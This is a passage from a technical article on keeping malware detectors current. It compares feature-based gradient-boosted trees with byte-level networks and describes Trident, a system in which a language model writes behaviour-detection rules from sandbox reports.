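| BODMAS (Windows) | 7 | 0.795 | 0.613 | 0.810 |
| AndroZoo (Android) | 24 | 0.879 | 0.780 | 0.855 |

The percentages refer to the initial training months. In the test months, analysts label a limited number of chosen files. SEED did much better than HCL with few labels, but more labels still help. On the Android data, two general methods for reducing forgetting scored 0.930 and 0.938 with full labels.

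SEED uses parsed features, while replay for a byte-level network would need the programs themselves. A memory of 100,000 files takes up about 1 gigabyte at 10 kilobytes per EMBER vector, compared with 100 gigabytes for the programs if they average 1 megabyte each. A company can easily store 100 gigabytes, but the network also has to reread it during training.

Keeping all the old data can also make a detector worse. Ceschin and colleagues retrained a random forest every month on all the AndroZoo apps to date, and the share of malware it caught fell from almost 70% in January 2017 to under 5% in March 2019. The forest may have learned little from the new apps because the old ones heavily outnumbered them. The forest retrained from scratch on recent apps caught 69% over the whole test, but that figure includes 2016, when most of the apps appeared, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

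### Checking for new false alarms

Retraining changes the scores of all files, including benign ones that the old version handled correctly. The team has to set the threshold again, using benign files that the new version has not trained on. The team needs many of these files. At a target false positive rate of 0.1%, a test on 1,000 benign files should produce one false alarm, and a detector with twice the target rate should produce two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With 50,000 files, the counts would be about 50 and 100. Setting the threshold takes the same work for both kinds of detector, and recent benign programs are hard to collect because of copyright.

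Problems found in testing take longer to fix in a byte-level network than in a GBDT. If a new GBDT flags a popular installer, a developer can see which features raised its score, change or drop one, and retrain in minutes. With a byte-level network, the developer has to work out what the false alarms have in common, collect more benign files of that kind, and train again for hours or weeks. MalwareFormer would probably need many more benign installers in its training set to stop its false alarms on high-entropy files.

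### Can language models write the features?

In Trident, Saul and colleagues use a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to write detection rules from sandbox reports, which record how suspect programs behave when run in a controlled environment. The model read the report for each of the 4,307 malicious programs from the first month of BODMAS, picked out suspicious behaviours and wrote a rule for each behaviour, producing 13,998 rules.

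Software then tested the rules. A rule had to match the program it came from, raise no false alarm on 7,006 benign programs, and run without frequent errors. One rule checked for changes to the computer's internet proxy settings, which the model had classified as suspicious. It matched 158 benign programs, so the software dropped it. In total, 8,648 rules passed.

Trident takes a majority vote among these rules, a GBDT with EMBER features and the language model's own verdict on the report. To save money, it queries the language model only when the rules and the GBDT disagree. The table gives averages over the months after training.

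| Detector | Malware caught | Benign files wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDT, never retrained | 93.6% | 0.10% | 0.966 |
| GBDT, retrained monthly with 1% new labels | 95.8% | 0.08% | 0.978 |
| Behaviour rules alone | 94.2% | 1.60% | 0.964 |
| Trident, never updated | 96.4% | 0.03% | 0.982 |

The GBDT that was never retrained had an F1 of about 0.91 by the end of the year, while Trident's stayed at 0.975. In the last month, the GBDT missed 15% of the malware from families it had trained on. The rules, with the language model deciding unclear cases, missed 3%. Within a family, the programs' files had evidently changed more than their behaviour.

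The rules' false alarms show why a team has to test the complete detector. No single rule had flagged any of the 7,006 benign programs, yet together the rules wrongly flagged 1.6% of benign files in later months. A rule that matches one benign file in 100,000 will usually pass a test on 7,006, but thousands of such rules together can flag many benign files.

Language models reduce one kind of expert work here, since nobody had to write or check the rules by hand. But Trident still needs expert labels for the first month, a collection of benign programs, and the EMBER code that extracts features for its GBDT. A change in the format of the sandbox reports could also break the rules, much as a new release of LIEF can change EMBER's features.

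Trident avoids the 66 labels a month that the retrained GBDT used, but it has to run every file in a sandbox. At five minutes each, the roughly 6,600 files in an average month would take one machine 23 days. Most of the malware that the rules missed had left a nearly empty report because it detected the sandbox or crashed in it.

The language model's training data may also have covered some of the malware, because it runs to January 2025 and the BODMAS files are years older. Saul and colleagues checked this with malware that first appeared in 2026. Rules that a related model wrote from 4,307 samples caught 93.9% of 589 others, close to the 94.2% on BODMAS, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation. Because both groups of samples come from the same year, the test doesn't measure how long the rules last. It also doesn't measure how many false alarms they raise on benign programs from 2026.

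### Where the maintenance goes

A byte-level network needs no extraction code and no vocabulary, as the paper that introduced MalConv argued. Using one in place of EMBER's features would have avoided one major public revision in seven years.

Both kinds of detector need recent benign files, labels for new malware and a new threshold after each update. Byte-level networks take hours or weeks to retrain instead of minutes, and developers can correct a bad feature only by finding or generating the right training files. Learning from bytes therefore reduces the work of maintaining parsing code but adds work on data, labels and computing.

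This can still be worthwhile for a company with millions of labeled files and plenty of GPUs, or for a file format that has no reliable parser. Ceschin, Berruz Chungata, Amalapuram, Saul and their colleagues all worked with parsed features or sandbox reports, so we don't yet know how often a byte-level network would need retraining to match a regularly updated GBDT.
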